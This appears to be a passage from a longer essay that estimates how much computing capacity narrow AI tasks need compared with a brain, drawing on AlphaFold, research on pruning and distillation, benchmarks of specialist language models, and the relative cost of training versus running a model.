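A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Predicting the shape from the order of the amino acids is about as self-contained as a difficult task can be, and it doesn't require understanding people's motives or social behavior. The input is a string in a 20-letter alphabet, the output is the positions of the atoms, and laboratory measurements show whether the prediction is right.

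AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind released in 2021, predicts many protein structures almost as accurately as laboratories can measure them. Its parameters, about 93 million at one byte each, would take up less than a ten-thousandth of the memory that Mistral Large 4 needs.

AlphaFold's parameter count understates the storage and computation it uses. Before making a prediction, the program searches databases for related proteins in other organisms, because amino acids that touch in the folded chain tend to change together in evolution. The full set of databases takes up more than two terabytes, about twice as much as Large 4. The program also does calculations for every pair of amino acids in the chain, so a long protein takes far more computation than a short one. Everything in the databases concerns proteins, so AlphaFold covers a narrow subject even though it stores a lot of data.

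AlphaFold also can't be compared with a brain, because hardly anyone can work out a protein's shape by thinking about it, so the task has no f. AlphaFold is good evidence that a narrow system can master a hard closed task, but it doesn't show how much of a brain such a system could replace.

### When a narrow skill takes broad training

A task can be narrow and still be hard to learn by itself. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) demonstrated this with an artificial puzzle in *On the creation of narrow AI*. A small neural network receives 64 random bits (zeros and ones) and four control bits, each of which stands for a fixed group of four positions among the 64. If one control bit is on, the network must output whether the number of ones in that group is odd or even. If all four are on, it must do the same for all 16 positions together. The network is not given the positions in each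 group.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the 16-position puzzle alone, and none had learned it after 2 × 10^9 examples. They trained another 40 on a mixture of that puzzle and the four smaller ones. Of these, 27 learned the 16-position puzzle, most of them within 2 × 10^8 examples.

The large puzzle is hard to learn directly because a nearly correct solution does no better than guessing. If a network counts 15 of the 16 positions, the missing bit makes it wrong half the time. There are about 5 × 10^14 ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that is also trained on the small puzzles can find each group of four positions separately and then combine the four results.

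Michaud and colleagues think the network's first layer solves the small puzzles and its second layer combines the answers. In line with this, networks with only one hidden layer learned more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded. But these networks still did better on the mixture than on the large puzzle alone, so combining results in a later layer can't be the only benefit of broad training.

The finished networks had no more than two hidden layers of 128 units each. Learning the skill required training on a broader set of tasks, but the network that performed it was still small. The extra tasks were components of the skill, so the training needed only that kind of breadth. Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks behave this way to the same degree. They point out that developers don't have to train self-driving cars on a broad collection of text.

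### Cutting one skill out of a general network

A developer who has trained a broad network may want to keep one skill and discard the rest. One method is pruning, which in its simplest form works like this:

1. Switch off one neuron and measure how much the network's error on the wanted task changes.
2. Do the same for every other neuron, and rank them.
3. Remove neurons, starting with those that made the least difference.
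4. Train what is left for a short time on the wanted task, to repair the damage.

Extracting a narrow system from a broader network would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of puzzles, then tried to remove neurons so that the networks kept one skill and lost the other. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed neurons, but with 1,000 more training steps, networks could lose more neurons and still recover their accuracy. This training often partly restored the unwanted skill too. The amount of overlap between the skills varied even among networks that differed only in their random starting values.

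Michaud and colleagues could remove more neurons, without the unwanted skill returning, when they first trained the network with a penalty for every neuron it used. The penalty for a neuron was √(w₁² + w₂² + …), where the w's are the strengths of its connections. This favours a network with a few strong neurons and many at zero over one in which every neuron contributes a little.

The main alternative is distillation, in which a small network (the student) learns to copy the outputs of a large one (the teacher). The teacher's outputs contain more information than a list of right answers. For a handwritten 4, it may give some probability to 9, which tells the student that the two look alike. To bring out these smaller probabilities, the developer divides the teacher's scores by a number T, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

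probability of answer i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the score for answer i. The student then learns to match the whole set of probabilities.

Michaud and colleagues compared how small a network could be made by pruning, distillation and training from scratch while still recognising handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy. Their starting network had 2,400 hidden neurons and read all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. With fewer than 25 hidden neurons, only pruning reached the 97% target reliably. Only part of this hundredfold reduction comes from narrowing the task, because a network that reads all ten digits can also be much smaller than 2,400 neurons.

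They also tried to specialise a language model in Python code by pruning Llama-3.2-1B, a general model with about one billion parameters, and training it further on Python files. For a given final size and amount of new training data, it predicted the files much better than networks trained from scratch or distilled from an eight-billion-parameter teacher. This comparison favours the pruned model because the data used to train the original Llama model aren't counted. Michaud and colleagues measured only how well each network predicted the next token, so the result doesn't show which networks would write working programs.

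After a moderate amount of further training, networks that had lost random components did about as well as those that had lost the components least relevant to Python. Michaud and colleagues found no "Python region" in the model comparable to a brain's language areas, though they ranked components in a simple way and can't rule out that a better method would find one. A developer can still fit a skill into a smaller network without locating it, provided that further training can rebuild it there.

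These experiments can't settle whether a general model's ability comes from many separate skills or from one method that it applies to everything. If the skills are separate, it should be possible to transfer a few of them into a small model at full strength. If there is one method, a narrow model may have to contain most of it and would be hard to make as strong as the general model. The parts that every difficult task shares, like the brain's multiple-demand system, would then set a minimum for f.

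### Small specialists against large general models

Language models built for particular professions sometimes outperform general models on real tasks. *SteuerLLM* (2026) tested models on German tax-law examinations worth 1,035.5 points. The full-size SteuerLLM, trained on tax-law data, outperformed the general models, including a version of Mistral Small that scored 20%. A smaller SteuerLLM with 10 billion parameters scored 16%, about as well as several general models with 14 to 32 billion. In this subject, specialisation made up for up to about a threefold difference in size. But 16% is a failing mark, so the 10-billion-parameter model still cannot do the task.

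The saving in size was similar in German medicine. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) further trained a general model with seven billion parameters on medical text filtered from the web. The resulting model performed about as well as a general model with 24 billion parameters on three of four medical tests. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also argue for specialist models in hospital management in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*.

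General models do better than narrow ones on unfamiliar inputs. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) trained models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to process Italian medical text, then tested them on six datasets left out of the training. The training still helped, but much less than on familiar data. A general model with 32 billion parameters did better overall after seeing only four examples of each task.

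*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested whether models could interpret evidence from scientific experiments, including images. Four models specialised in science averaged 25.0%, compared with 37.3% for 24 general models. The two groups also differed in size and training, as the paper acknowledges, so specialisation may not have caused the gap. However, the best specialist described scored only 29.0% with 397 billion parameters, and small size is unlikely to explain that result.

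Size helps even within a single subject. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers on 3,076 medical questions. Pairing models by provider kept training methods roughly the same within each pair. The larger model scored 8.7 percentage points higher on average. However, two of the smaller models differed by 24.4 points, more than the gap between any smaller model and the larger one from the same provider. How well a developer trains a small model can therefore matter more than its size.

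The tax and German medical results suggest that specialisation reduces the size of a language model by a factor of about three, far less than the hundredfold reduction in the original argument. One reason is that all these specialised models must still read and write ordinary language, and most started as general models. Chess networks and AlphaFold don't need capacity for language because their inputs aren't sentences.

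Specialising a model can also make it worse at other things. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) turned a general model with eight billion parameters into specialists in chemistry, physics and multilingual tasks, then distilled those specialists into another model. The training methods differed in how they balanced skill in the chosen subject against performance on unfamiliar material, and none was best at both. A single-purpose machine can be poor at other subjects, but it still needs to handle new cases within its own, and the Italian results suggest that small specialists are prone to doing badly on these.

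### Running a system and training it

Carlsmith estimates that training ResNet-152, an image classifier, took about 10^19 operations, a billion times the 10^10 it uses to classify one picture. A camera that classified ten pictures per second would take more than three years to use as many operations as the training did. A thousand such cameras would take little more than a day.

The gap is wider for a small system that learns from a large one. Meta trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama that served as Michaud and colleagues' teacher on about 15 trillion tokens. Training normally takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is

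6 × 8 × 10^9 × 1.5 × 10^13 ≈ 7 × 10^23 operations.

On Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain would take about 23 years to perform that many operations. Suppose a developer then distils the teacher into a student with 100 million parameters, using 10 billion tokens. Processing those tokens with the teacher, at two operations per parameter per token, takes 1.6 × 10^20 operations. Training the student takes another 6 × 10^18. Making the student therefore takes less than a four-thousandth of the operations needed to make the teacher.

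A small system can also depend on a larger effort without distillation. A pruned model starts out larger. The German medical model never had more than seven billion parameters, but it began with general training by its original developer. In each case, somebody else's broad training supplied skills that would have been slow or impossible to learn from the narrow data alone, as in the bit puzzle.

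Whether to count this cost depends on what the estimate is for. It doesn't count towards the hardware in a hearing aid, which only has to run the finished program. Nor does it belong in a comparison with the throughput of an adult typist's brain, since that figure leaves out childhood and schooling. Each buyer pays a share of it, and Drexler notes that developers can spread it over any number of copies.

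A forecast of when the machine will exist has to count all the resources needed to develop it, as it did for Deep Speech 2. If the only practical way to make a good pocket translator is to distil it from a strong general model, the translator will arrive after that model, even if it needs only a thousandth of the capacity to run. The general model need not match a person at everything, and the eight-billion-parameter Llama certainly doesn't, but it has to be good at the task in question. For a task that draws on general knowledge, that may require a very capable general system. Developers can train systems directly for tasks such as chess and protein folding, so they don't need a general model first.

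### A test for narrowness

A task is narrow enough for the argument to hold if a system with a small fraction of a brain's capacity can do it to the required standard on new inputs, without calling on a larger system while it runs. A builder can check this as follows:

1. Decide on the standard and the range of inputs before choosing a system. Captioning clear speech and producing a record that a court can rely on are different tasks.
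2. Test a small system on inputs from people and places that played no part in its training. Include rare cases, and give more weight to mistakes that do more harm.
3. Give the same inputs to the best general system available. If it does much better, try a larger specialist. If that closes the gap, the task is narrow but needs more capacity than expected. If only general training closes it, the task isn't narrow.
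4. Add up everything the small system uses while it runs, including databases, and compare the total throughput and memory with a brain's.

The third step works only if the general system succeeds on inputs where the narrow system fails. If both fail on the same inputs, the builder has to compare them with a person, as Zouhar and colleagues did.

Predicting protein structure passes the test as a narrow task, though the system has to store a large database. Translating single sentences of ordinary text probably passes too, but translating documents full of jokes and allusions doesn't. Whether driving passes depends on how the builder treats rare events. A car that may stop and ask a remote operator for help can have a narrower system, but it would have no time to ask if it came upon a loose mattress on a motorway. Medical advice fails if patients can raise any topic, while answering a single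 question, such as whether an X-ray shows a broken wrist, may well pass.

A task that fails the test may still need less than a whole brain's throughput. Mistral Large 4 is a general model, yet serving one user takes about a thousandth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. If a model like that can do a broad task well enough, the lower requirement comes from a low e, not from the brain's division into specialised regions.
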